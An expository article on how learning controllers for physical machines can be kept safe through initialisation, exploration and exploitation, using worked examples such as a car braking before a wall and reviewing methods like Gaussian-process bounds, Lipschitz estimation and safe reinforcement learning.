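# Safety guarantees for learning controllers in initialisation, exploration and exploitation, and whether one method can cover all three

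## Controllers that learn while they run, and the three phases of learning

A controller is the part of a machine that sets, many times a second, what the machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes or how fast a drone's rotors turn. Engineers usually design it in advance from a mathematical model of the machine. A learning controller also improves from data the machine produces while running, which helps when nobody has an accurate model, for instance because the payload changes between flights. But such a controller has to run a real system before it has learned how that system behaves. It can cause damage at switch-on, when it has no data of its own; while it tries actions with uncertain results; and later, when it relies on what it has learned. Engineers have methods for guarding each stage, but it is much less clear whether one guarantee can cover the whole run.

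### The control loop

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop in its standard form. Time runs in steps. At step k the system has a state xₖ, a list of numbers that describes its situation, such as the position and speed of a car. The controller reads the state and picks an action uₖ, say a brake pressure. The dynamics f then fix the next state:

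xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here wₖ stands for disturbances such as gusts or bumps. The controller reads the new state and the loop starts again. Control engineers tend to call the rule that turns states into actions, uₖ = π(xₖ), the "controller", and machine-learning researchers tend to call it the "policy". A constraint is a condition that the state and the action must meet at every step, written g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0, such as the car staying on this side of the wall or the motor staying below its maximum temperature. A cost function scores how well the system does its task.

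An engineer who knew f, the constraints and the cost exactly could find π by solving an optimisation problem before switching anything on. In practice, some of this knowledge is missing. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits each of the three into a part that comes from prior knowledge and a part that must come from data. Classical robust control assumes a bound on the unknown effects and uses one fixed controller designed to cope with anything within that bound. This works, but Brunke and colleagues note that controllers designed for the worst case usually perform poorly.

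Reinforcement learning needs no model of the dynamics. The program tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more reward. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, a program learns to swing up a pole hinged to a cart by pushing the cart left, pushing it right or doing nothing. With some probability ε, it ignores its current policy and picks one of these actions at random. It might never find a better way to swing the pole without these random actions, but they sometimes make its performance worse in the middle of training. Nothing in the basic algorithm guarantees that a constraint holds. A violation in simulation means restarting the run, but on hardware it may destroy the cart. The tutorial's overview of methods lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model as "none intrinsic".

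Learning-based control combines the two traditions. The engineer keeps a model, or at least some trusted structure, uses data to fill in the rest, and tries to preserve the guarantees of control theory. These guarantees range in strength from certainty that the safety constraints will hold to only a penalty for violating them.

### Why safety concerns whole trajectories

A system can meet its constraints and still be unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but even with brakes that slow it by 8 m/s every second, it would need about 125 m to stop. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) identifies them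 with the states that meet the constraints but lie outside the largest safe set.

This matters for design because it is not enough to forbid actions that violate a constraint at the next step. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a controller following this rule can still reach a state where every available action violates a constraint, because of a mistake it made earlier, while every constraint still held.

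The engineer needs a set of states with no such traps. A set is invariant if, from every state inside it, some allowed action keeps the system inside it. (Textbooks call this control invariance, and reserve forward invariance for a set that the system stays inside under one fixed policy.) If an invariant set lies within the constraints, a system that starts there can stay safe indefinitely. The largest such set is the viability kernel. From any state outside it, no sequence of allowed actions can keep the system within the constraints.

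For a car and a wall the kernel takes a few lines of algebra. Let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed, and θ the braking strength, meaning the deceleration at full braking. A car at speed v needs v²/(2θ) metres to stop, so consider all states with

d ≥ v²/(2θ)

Under full braking, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/(2θ) also shrinks at the rate v, because v falls at the rate θ. The spare room between them therefore stays constant until the car stops, and a car that starts with spare room never runs out of it. A car that starts without it hits the wall whatever it does, because no action stops the car in a shorter distance than full braking. The inequality thus describes the largest invariant set exactly. This set is rarely so easy to find. Schoellig and colleagues note that the standard numerical method works on a grid over all states and that the computation it needs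 grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers often settle for a smaller invariant set that they can compute.

Even for the car, the boundary of the set depends on θ, so an engineer who doesn't know how well the brakes work can't tell which states are safe.

### A car with unknown brakes

The following example adapts one from *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026). A car starts 50 m from a wall. The controller chooses the car's initial speed and then brakes fully. A higher speed is better, as long as the car stops before the wall. The braking strength θ is fixed, but the controller's only information about it is that it lies between 4 and 8 m/s².

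With 50 m of room, the highest safe entry speed is √(2 · 50 · θ), or 10√θ. If the true value of θ is 6.25, the highest safe speed is 25 m/s, but the controller can only use an assumed value, with or without a reason to think it adequate.

| Assumed braking strength (m/s²) | Entry speed (m/s) | Distance the car really needs (m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (worst case) | 20.0 | 32 | stops 18 m short of the wall |
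| 6 (midpoint of the range) | 24.5 | 48 | stops 2 m short |
| 6.25 (the truth) | 25.0 | 50 | stops at the wall |
| 6.5 (a plausible best guess) | 25.5 | 52 | hits the wall at 5 m/s |
| 8 (best case) | 28.3 | 64 | hits the wall at 13 m/s |

The distance the car needs is 50 m times the assumed value divided by the true one. The run is safe exactly when the assumed value does not exceed the true value, and an estimate only 4% too high makes the car crash on the first run. The midpoint happens to work here, but if the true value had been 5, the car would have needed 60 m with the same estimate.

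A plausible model is any description of a system that prior knowledge and the data so far have not ruled out. For the car, every θ between 4 and 8 gives a plausible model, and only entry speeds of 20 m/s or less are safe under all of them. Saligrama uses plausible models to define safe adaptation. The controller may change its behaviour as data arrive, but its safety guarantee must hold under every model that was plausible at the start. Its performance is compared with that of a controller designed with the true model from the start. By that measure the cautious car gives up 5 m/s, a fifth of the speed it could have had, and the reason to learn is to reduce that loss.

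### Gaussian processes and their error bands

The car has one unknown number, but most machines have an unknown function, such as the aerodynamic force on a drone at every combination of speed and tilt. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of such a function that gives a prediction and an error band at every point. It uses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) uses a common kernel, the squared exponential, in which the correlation falls off with the distance r between the points as exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls. A measurement therefore narrows the band nearby and hardly affects it far away. After a single, almost noise-free measurement, the band has 47% of its original width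 at a distance of half a length scale, 80% at one length scale and 99% at two.

The band is reliable only if the kernel is well chosen. If the engineer sets ℓ to twice its correct value, the band at a point that should have kept 80% of its width shrinks to 47%, with no new data to justify the change. Schoellig and colleagues show the effect on a car that learns the height of bumpy terrain from measurements with a gap in the middle. A well-tuned Gaussian process gives a band that widens across the gap, but badly chosen settings give a wrong curve with a narrow band around it. This is the worst kind of failure for safety, because the band is narrowest where the prediction is wrong.

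The band can also be read in two ways, which *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) compares. In the Bayesian reading, the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the band describes the uncertainty that remains after the data. The frequentist reading does not make that assumption and concerns how often the band would contain the true function if someone repeated the measurements many times.

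*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses a frequentist bound to define plausible models for an unknown function. The bound is a band μ(z) ± √β · σ(z), where z is a state and action together, μ the prediction, σ its standard deviation and β a safety factor. A model is plausible if it stays inside every band computed so far, at every z, so the set of plausible models can only shrink. With a suitable β, the probability that the true dynamics remain in this set through all updates is at least 1 − δ, where the engineer chooses δ. However, β depends on B, an upper bound on how complicated the true function may be (formally, on its norm in the kernel's function space), and the engineer has to know B beforehand. If B is too small, the theorem no longer applies, and the engineer cannot tell this from the formulas.

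### Initialisation, exploration and exploitation

Initialisation is the phase in which the engineer chooses the first controller and switches it on. The set of plausible models is largest here because the new controller has produced no data yet, although there may be a physical model or old records from similar machines. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, treat this as a separate problem, which they call "safe initialization". They argue that a learning method collects its first data by running its first policy on the real equipment, so that policy must at least keep the system stable and should in general respect the constraints. Stability is also a mathematical requirement in their setting, because policy iteration, a standard family of learning algorithms, converges only from a stabilising first policy.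 For the car, initialisation means choosing 20 m/s.

In the exploration phase, the controller takes actions partly to learn from their results. It has some data, but several models that call for different behaviour are still plausible. Brunke and colleagues describe the dilemma: the controller can act on the data it has, or take an action that looks worse, and may be unsafe, to get better data. Some exploration is unavoidable. Rantzer (2026) notes in *Minimax optimal dual control* that the part of the dynamics that describes an input's effect stays hidden until the controller uses that input. One popular strategy, optimism, treats untried actions as good until data show otherwise. Chakrabarty and colleagues object that on industrial equipment, the controller may discover that an action is bad by violating a constraint. The braking car can learn about its brakes safely, since even a slow stop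 yields a measurement of them.

Exploitation is the phase in which the controller uses what it has learned to perform the task. The plausible models now lie close together, but a calculation by Saligrama shows that the controller can still be unsafe. Suppose the car averages n noisy measurements of its braking strength and picks its next entry speed as if the average were exact. The average is too high half the time, so the car hits the wall on its next run with probability one half, however large n is. More data make the overshoot smaller but not rarer. The car therefore needs a margin below its estimate, which can shrink as data accumulate but must not reach zero.

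The phases can overlap or recur. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) distinguishes methods that explore in a dedicated period and then compute a controller from those that gather informative data while already pursuing the task. Control theorists call the combined problem dual control, because each action both advances the task and yields information. Rantzer's solution for one class of linear systems shows that the handover from exploration to exploitation can be gradual, since the optimal policy adds a random component to its actions while data are insufficient and drops it once they suffice. Schoellig and colleagues describe event-triggered schemes, which start learning again when the current model is no longer accurate enough, as might happen to the car after a change of tyres.

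The phases are therefore better treated as three sources of risk than as consecutive stages, because a single braking run can involve all of them. Safety proofs often cover only some. Chakrabarty and colleagues observe that many methods for learning a controller from data assume that a stabilising initial controller is already available. Prajapat and colleagues observe that reinforcement-learning methods that limit the expected total of violations typically protect only the final policy, not the runs that produced it.

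## What a safety guarantee has to state in each phase

Suppose the maker of the braking car advertises its controller as "99% safe". A buyer can't judge this without knowing which constraint the figure refers to, what period it covers, and what the maker assumed about the brakes and the road. The buyer also needs to know whether the figure applies to the controller as delivered, to every version the car tries while learning, or only to the final version. Published guarantees differ on all of these points.

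### How firmly the constraint holds

Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees by strength into three safety levels. At level III, the constraint is hard, meaning g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 at every step. At level II, it holds with at least a chosen probability p. At level I, the designer only discourages violations, for instance by letting g rise above zero and adding a penalty to the cost function when it does. One design can mix levels, with a hard limit on the motor's torque and a soft one on the car's position. The levels are independent of the three phases of learning, so a first controller can have a hard guarantee even if the learned controller that replaces it has only a penalty.

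Level I also includes limits on the expected total of violations over a run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and counts this among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward. But two controllers with the same average can differ greatly in how likely a given run is to contain a violation. Suppose the limit is an average of half an unsafe step per run. A car that spends one step in the danger zone on every second run meets the limit, and its chance of a violation in a given run is 50%. A car that spends 50 steps there in one run out of 100, and none in the others, also meets the limit, but its chance of a violation is 1%.

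According to an inequality in the survey, the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants a risk of at most 1% can therefore limit the expected number to 0.01. This limit is safe but can be much too strict. The car with the 50-step excursions has a 1% risk, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, fifty times the limit.

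### The period that the probability covers

The level II formula applies to each constraint and each step separately. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, contrast such pointwise constraints with a joint constraint on the whole trajectory:

pointwise: Pr(xₖ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ, for each k

joint: Pr(xₖ is safe for all k) ≥ 1 − δ

A controller that acts 100 times a second takes 360,000 steps an hour. With δ = 1%, it can break its constraints at an average of 3,600 steps per hour and still satisfy the pointwise guarantee.

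Per-episode claims, which cover one run from start to finish, have the same problem over many episodes. If each episode carries a 1% risk and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the first 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Without independence, it can be anywhere from 1%, if the failures always occur together, to 100%, if exactly one episode in the hundred always fails. Independence is doubtful for a learning controller because one wrong assumption about the brakes affects many runs.

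A designer can also start from the total risk and work backwards. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the risk over the hour within 1%, the designer can allow each step a risk of about one in 36 million. This requires knowing the number of steps in advance, but a controller that explores until it has learned enough has no fixed finishing time.

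Lew and colleagues bound the risk for the whole run instead of dividing it among steps. The unknowns in their problem are parameters, such as the mass of a payload, that stay fixed during a run. The controller uses data to compute confidence sets of parameter values, built so that with probability at least 1 − δ the true values lie in every set it ever computes. It carries out only plans that are safe for all values in the current set. If the sets contain the true values, every step is safe, however long the run. Likewise, if the cautious car's braking strength is at least 4 m/s², entering at 20 m/s is safe every time.

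A guarantee also has to state what its probability averages over. In Prajapat and colleagues' setting, the dynamics are fixed and δ covers the randomness in the measurement noise. In Lew and colleagues' setting, δ also covers the random draw of the system itself. For example, a robot's payload may vary, and the initial confidence set may miss an unusual one. Part of a 1% risk can then come from such payloads, and someone who keeps loading the robot with one of them can't rely on the 99%.

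### Safety during training and safety after convergence

Learning produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) classifies methods by which of these policies have to be safe. One class aims for safety after convergence, which concerns only the policy that learning settles on. These methods typically use penalties to steer learning towards safe policies. They learn efficiently because nothing restricts exploration, but the earlier policies may be unsafe.

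Safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to meet the constraints. In some methods, the designer specifies a set of safe policies in advance, usually with a control barrier function (a function that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge). The algorithm moves any policy that leaves the set back into it. This requires a lot of prior knowledge about the system. Other methods start from a single safe policy and add new ones only when the data confirm they are safe. These methods need less prior knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues rate them more conservative in exploration.

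Published algorithms with weaker kinds of safety constraint tend to have guarantees that cover fewer phases, if they have any. Wachi and colleagues tabulate 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with the system under a limit on expected total violations. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has a guarantee both before and after convergence. Of the eight algorithms with a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability one, seven have guarantees for both periods.

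These labels leave out the assumptions behind a guarantee and whether it covers the final policy. The two surveys classify RL-CBF, a 2019 method that combines reinforcement learning with a control barrier function, differently. Wachi and colleagues list it as safe during training, while Zhao and colleagues list it as safe only after convergence and stress that its guarantee depends on partly known dynamics and a well-calibrated Gaussian process. Wachi and colleagues also count every algorithm that learns purely from recorded data as safe during training, because it doesn't interact with the system while it learns. Three of the six such algorithms in their table have no guarantee for the policy they produce, so that policy may be unsafe once it is running on the system.

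Neither of Zhao and colleagues' classes provides a way to obtain a safe initial policy. Specifying a set of safe policies in advance requires prior knowledge, and gradually enlarging a set requires a policy that is already safe. For example, their table of assumptions lists a default policy that meets the constraints as a requirement of a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

This is easy to overlook because learning is usually divided into two periods. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method qualifies by covering either one. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats reinforcement learning as training followed by deployment. Chakrabarty and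 colleagues come closer to naming three phases because they treat safe initialisation separately, but they don't set out a guarantee for each phase. The three-way division is not standard in the field.

### How each phase depends on the one before

Treating initialisation separately is useful because each phase's guarantee is a premise of the next.

| Phase | What the guarantee promises | What it assumes | Who must supply this |
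|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The first controller keeps the system within its constraints before it has any data of its own | A valid model with error bounds, or representative records from earlier operation | The engineer, from physics, tests or similar machines |
| Exploration | Every trial action and every intermediate policy is safe | An initial safe set or a backup controller, and error bounds that stay valid as data arrive | The initialisation phase for the safe start, the engineer for the bounds on noise and smoothness |
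| Exploitation | The learned controller stays safe for as long as it runs | A model accurate enough wherever the controller takes the system, and a system that has not changed since | The exploration phase for the data, the operator for stable conditions |

*SafeAdapt* (2026) illustrates how later policies depend on the first. The method adapts an existing policy by gradient steps, small changes to its parameters. After each step, it moves the parameters back into a region where every policy is safe in the critical states of the original task, so the policy stays safe on that task after any number of updates. But the region comes from the source policy, so the guarantee can't make an unsafe source policy safe. The guarantee also assumes greedy execution, in which the policy always takes its top-ranked action, so it doesn't cover occasional random actions for exploration.

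A separate safety controller can provide the initialisation guarantee, so the learning policy does not have to be safe at the start. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes an experiment in which a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, learned to follow a vertical trajectory from an arbitrarily poor first policy. A safety controller took over whenever the drone came too close to danger. The researchers had computed this controller in advance, assuming that unknown effects would change the drone's acceleration by at most 1.5 m/s², and the guarantee depends on that bound. After about 60 seconds, the drone roughly followed the trajectory, and the safety controller intervened only during steep descents.

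If three teams each guarantee the safety of one phase (initialisation, exploration or exploitation), and each guarantee holds with 99% probability for the whole phase, then by Boole's inequality all three phases are safe with probability at least 97%. If the exploitation team's 99% instead applies to each run of the car, the probability that all three phases are safe falls to about 36% after 100 runs, assuming failures are independent.

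Even the 97% figure holds only if the assumptions agree across phases. If the initialisation team assumed a braking strength of at least 4 m/s² and the exploitation team assumed at least 5 m/s², the combined figure does not apply to a car that brakes at 4.5 m/s², because the exploitation guarantee does not cover that car. Multiplying or adding probabilities cannot correct this.

### One guarantee for the whole run

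A whole-run guarantee, also called a uniform guarantee, replaces the three claims with one. Let k = 0 be the moment of switch-on, with the system in its initial safe set. The guarantee is then, for every model f that is plausible at that moment:

Pr( g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for all k ≥ 0, if f is the true model ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here uₖ is the action the machine takes, whether it comes from the first controller, an exploratory plan, the learned policy or a backup. The statement has one set of assumptions, which define the plausible models, and one total failure probability, δ. The version by Lew and colleagues is slightly weaker, because it averages over the plausible models instead of holding for each one.

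To prove such a statement, a designer needs error bounds that are valid at all times at once. An ordinary 99% confidence interval is valid for one amount of data, fixed in advance. A controller that recomputes the interval after every run gives it many opportunities to miss the truth, and the chance that it misses at least once can be well above 1%. Bounds for all times limit the probability of ever missing, and are wider as a result. For the Gaussian-process band from the previous section, Prajapat and colleagues use the multiplier

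√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ) )

where n is the number of state variables, s the noise level and K the matrix of kernel values between the data points. The determinant term grows as the controller gathers information. The failure probability δ sits inside a logarithm and a square root, so a smaller δ costs little: with four state variables and the same data, cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% widens the band by at most a third. B, the engineer's bound on the function's complexity, has a much more direct effect, and no choice of δ compensates for setting it too low, since δ counts only the failures that can occur when the assumptions are true.

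The controller also needs what control engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe action exists now, one will exist at every later step. Lew and colleagues obtain it by requiring each exploratory plan to end in the initial safe set, where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. The next search for a plan then starts with at least one safe option, which is to stay in that set. If the task is impossible, for example because an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal, the robot may explore for ever, but it will stay safe.

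A safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation, does not automatically have this property. The filter in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) guarantees safe actions only while its optimisation problem has a solution. Otherwise, the method switches to a trial procedure designed to restore a solution before the system leaves the safe set. The proof holds only if the sampling rate is high enough.

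Switching between controllers needs its own proof, even when each controller is safe on its own. Suppose the car has learned that its brakes achieve 6.25 m/s² and is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 m from the wall. The engineer wants to use the original cautious controller as a backup. Its proof assumes braking of only 4 m/s², at which the car would need 78 m to stop. The car is safe under full braking, but the backup's guarantee does not apply in this state. The engineer has to extend that guarantee using the new data, or keep the car in states where the old one holds.

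The timing of a switch can also cause problems. Suppose the car keeps measuring its brakes and speeds up as soon as its estimate is high enough. It is then especially likely to switch when measurement errors have pushed the estimate up. A bound proved for a fixed number of measurements does not account for this selection effect, but a bound that holds for all times at once does, because it holds whenever the data trigger the switch.

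Finally, the guarantee has to state a single limit, δ, on the probability of a safety violation over the whole run. Lew and colleagues divide δ into 2n equal shares, two for each of the n state variables. One covers the risk that the initial beliefs exclude the true parameters, and the other covers the risk of misleading noise during learning. With six state variables and δ = 1%, each share is about 0.08%. Adding exploration phases or switching to the task does not require a larger δ, because neither can cause a violation while the confidence sets contain the true parameters.

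A safety guarantee can cover every phase of learning without limiting the absolute risk. *Safe Learning of Adaptive Control Policies for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitoring service that learns while it looks after real patients. Its designers choose prior beliefs that make the first policy conservative, and give them enough weight that early data can't shift the policy abruptly. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in use is at least as safe as the optimal one at every epoch, from the first policy to the last. Safety here means the time until a patient reaches a critical state. The method learns more slowly as a result, and monitoring costs are higher. Because the guarantee is relative to the optimal policy, it allows any risk that policy accepts to save on monitoring, and it puts no limit on how many patients become critical.

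Lew et al. and Prajapat et al. each prove an absolute guarantee that holds through both exploration and exploitation with a single δ. Both assume that the system starts in a known safe set, with a controller that can keep it there under every plausible model. Initialisation must provide that set and controller.

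## Obtaining a first controller that is safe

An engineer can design the initial safe set and its controller for the worst case, compute both from old records, adopt a controller that already runs the machine, or train a policy in simulation. A few methods start without any safe controller, but they have other requirements that can be just as hard to meet.

### Worst-case design and existing controllers

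Worst-case design needs bounds but no data. The cautious car's 20 m/s, for example, relies on a guaranteed braking deceleration of 4 m/s². If the engineer trusts the brakes to deliver only 2 m/s², the car has to enter at 14.1 m/s.

The calculation becomes difficult with more state variables. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) discusses a 2019 method by Dean and colleagues that uses convex optimisation to find a control law for a linear system. The law keeps the system within its constraints despite disturbances and model errors, but only from one fixed starting state and for a limited number of steps. The optimisation problem grows with the number of steps, so the method can't produce a controller for an indefinite run. A safe controller may also exist even if the solver finds none, because the method's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

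Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*, start learning from an existing controller, because many devices normally run on control laws that engineers found by experience or other design methods. Their algorithm builds a family of controllers around the existing one and searches it by Thompson sampling. It draws a guess about the costs at random from the current probability distribution and runs the controller that would be best if the guess were right.

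Years of trouble-free operation are good evidence that the existing controller is safe, at least in the conditions in which it ran, but much weaker evidence that its variants are. Zheng and colleagues show that the mean square of the state stays bounded, but a bounded state can still violate a constraint. For a safety claim, the existing controller is probably more useful as a backup than as a template, though the engineer then has to know which states it works from.

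### Estimating steepness from old records

Old records can help when nobody has a trustworthy bound. Chakrabarty and colleagues write the dynamics as a trusted part plus an unknown one:

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + G φ(qₖ)

The matrices A and B hold the trusted part. The function φ is unknown. It depends on q, a combination of the state variables, and G marks the state variables it affects. For a pendulum, φ could be the pull of gravity and q the angle.

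The method never learns φ itself. It estimates only how steeply φ can change, which mathematicians measure by the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|φ(q₁) − φ(q₂)| ≤ L · |q₁ − q₂|

for all q₁ and q₂. The system rests at the origin, where φ is zero, so the inequality also gives |φ(q)| ≤ L · |q|. One number thus limits the unknown effect everywhere.

To estimate L, the engineer subtracts A x + B u from each recorded next state, which leaves the value of φ at that point. Every pair of records gives a slope, so 50 records give 1,225 slopes. None of them can exceed L, and the largest is usually slightly below it. The method therefore fits a smooth probability density to the slopes and takes the largest value at which the density reaches a small threshold β. Smoothing spreads the density slightly beyond the largest observed slope, which tends to raise the estimate above L, and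 a smaller β raises it further.

In tests on five functions with 100 samples each and β = 0.01, the average estimates were about 2% to 7% above the true value, and none of the 100 runs per function gave an estimate that was too low. The accompanying theorem assumes uniformly random samples and limits how far below L the largest observed slope is likely to lie. It doesn't prove the condition that safety depends on, which is that the smoothed estimate lies above L.

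The theorem also indicates roughly how much data the method needs. Its bound contains the number of samples multiplied by δ^(2m−1), where δ is the tolerated error and m is the number of variables in q. With δ = 0.1, going from one variable to three multiplies the required samples by 10,000, not counting any change in the bound's other constant.

### From the estimate to a controller

The second half of the method is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with matrices as unknowns, which standard software can solve efficiently. One unknown is a gain K, which gives the controller u = Kx. The other is a matrix P, which defines an energy-like quantity V(x) = xᵀPx. The program looks for a K and a P such that

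V(xₖ₊₁) ≤ α² V(xₖ), with α between 0 and 1,

for every φ whose Lipschitz constant is at most L. V then shrinks at every step and the state returns to rest.

If the actuators have limits, further conditions shrink the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 until Kx stays within those limits everywhere inside it. The state can't leave this ellipsoid because V never grows, so the solution provides both the controller and an invariant set in which it works. The theorem covers only actuator limits, so the engineer still has to check that the ellipsoid stays clear of walls and other limits on the state.

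A system with one state variable shows how the estimate enters. Suppose

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + 0.8 φ(xₖ)

and the engineer knows only that |φ(x)| ≤ L · |x|. The best linear controller is u = −x, which cancels the trusted part and leaves |xₖ₊₁| ≤ 0.8 L · |xₖ|. The system is certain to settle if L is below 1.25.

Overestimating the steepness does not compromise safety, because a controller that is safe for every function with a steepness up to 1.2 is also safe for one with a steepness of 1.1. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove this for the general case, and note that a very high estimate makes the controller conservative or leaves the program without a solution. The safety guarantee does not extend to underestimates.

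In simulations of the whole procedure, 50 records from a pendulum gave an estimate 4% above the true constant. The controller brought the pendulum to rest from 20 random starting points inside the ellipsoid without exceeding the torque limit, while policy iteration continued to improve the controller. For an unstable linear system with 20 state variables, 500 records gave an estimate of 0.43, against a true value of 0.34, and the controller stabilised the system from all 100 starting points.

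The benefit of safe initialisation depended on the learning algorithm. Without a torque limit, policy iteration eventually stabilised the pendulum even from a random first policy, though at a higher cost. With a form of value iteration that applies each new policy immediately, a random start made the state diverge at first. None of the simulated systems had noise, and the model has no term for it. In real measurements, noise alone can make two nearby records differ, so the slope between them comes out far too steep and the program may have no solution.

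### When the records miss the steepest part

Suppose the unknown function is φ(q) = 1.5 sin q. Its slope is 1.5 cos q, so it is steepest at q = 0 and its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. If the records cover only q between π/4 and π/2, the steepest slope they can contain is 1.5 cos(π/4), or 1.06. The true constant is 41% higher, which is far more than the margin that smoothing added in the tests.

In the one-variable system, an estimate of 1.06 gives a factor of 0.8 · 1.06 = 0.85, so the calculation certifies that every deviation shrinks by at least 15% per step. But the controlled system actually follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.2 sin xₖ, so small deviations grow by almost 20% per step, and the state settles about 1.03 away from where it should rest. With the correct constant, the factor would have been 1.2 and the program would have found no controller, which would at least have warned the engineer.

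Chakrabarty and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the function reaches its steepest slope within the range of the data. No calculation on the records can check this assumption, and more records from the same range don't help. The assumption can easily fail in practice. Air drag, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed, so its slope at 20 m/s is about twice its slope at 10 m/s, and records from slow flights understate the slope at higher speeds. Whoever operated the machine to produce the records presumably also kept it away from dangerous states, so the data are likely to be thinnest there.

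Some later methods avoid the single steepness estimate and look for a controller that works for every model consistent with the data. Ahmadi and colleagues review several. Guo and colleagues (2022) search for controllers that stabilise all polynomial systems that fit the data. Bisoffi and colleagues (2022) give a necessary and sufficient condition for linear systems, and Luppi and colleagues (2021) add safety constraints and compute invariant sets. These methods don't need data from the steepest part of the function, because a polynomial's behaviour inside the recorded range constrains its behaviour outside. But the true dynamics must be polynomial, and 1.5 sin q, for example, is not.

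### Gaps in a policy trained in simulation

In simulation, an engineer can start the machine in dangerous states and let it crash as often as necessary. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy this way and then relied on it during exploration. Their two simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a Skydio X2 drone, both fail if the controller does nothing. Training, with starts from anywhere in the state space, took 2 million steps for the cart and 2.5 million for the drone.

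The researchers then froze the safety policy and trained a second policy from scratch to reach target positions. At each step, a switching rule estimated whether the safety policy could still rescue the system, and gave that policy control when the risk became too high.

A mistake meant leaving the permitted range, for example by letting the pole tilt too far. The cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 exploration steps and the drone at most 7 in a million, while a standard learner without the safety policy made many more. Some runs had no mistakes.

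Much of the difference between runs came from the pretraining. For the cart, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies from different random seeds and ran three explorations with each. One policy allowed no mistakes in its three runs and the worst allowed more than 25, so a developer who trained only one policy could have ended up with either.

All of the cart's mistakes occurred while the safety policy was in control, so the rule had detected the danger but switched too late. Just before a typical failure, the neural networks that predict the safety policy's results gave very different predictions. These networks start from different random values, and their predictions tend to match only where they have had enough training data. The researchers conclude that pretraining had covered some regions of the state space too thinly. This is much like the gap in the records between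 π/4 and π/2, except that here the disagreement between predictions gives some warning. They suggest using this disagreement in the switching rule, or to direct pretraining towards the neglected regions.

Since both phases used the same simulated environments, differences between simulation and reality can't explain the mistakes. On hardware, such differences would be another source of error. Switching earlier eliminated the cart's mistakes in all runs, but the cart then reached few of its targets. Even with the setting the researchers preferred, it reached about 70% of them, compared with 98% for the unprotected learner.

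### The cost of learning to stabilise

Without a first controller, an unstable machine has to produce data while nothing stabilises it. For linear systems, standard methods of finding a stabilising controller first learn the whole system, which takes a number of samples proportional to the number of state variables. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Hu, Wierman and Qu, 2022) points out that the state can grow exponentially while the samples are being collected. A deviation that grows by 20% per step is 38 times its original size after 20 steps and over 80 million times after 100.

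Hu and colleagues shorten the wait by learning only the part of the dynamics that acts in the unstable directions. Under their assumptions, the number of samples grows roughly with the number of these directions instead of with n. The reduction is large for a structure with 100 state variables and only two unstable directions. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) addresses the same question for controllers that can't measure the whole state.

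Other systems are much harder. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) proves that for underactuated systems, which have fewer inputs than state variables, the number of samples required can grow exponentially with n. No algorithm can avoid this, because the limit comes from the information in the data. The paper also proves that the number of samples required is at most exponential in the controllability index, which is roughly the number of steps before the inputs can influence every state variable. A row of ten carts connected by springs, with a motor only on the first, has a high index. A machine with a separate input for every state variable has an index of one, and learning to stabilise it is easy.

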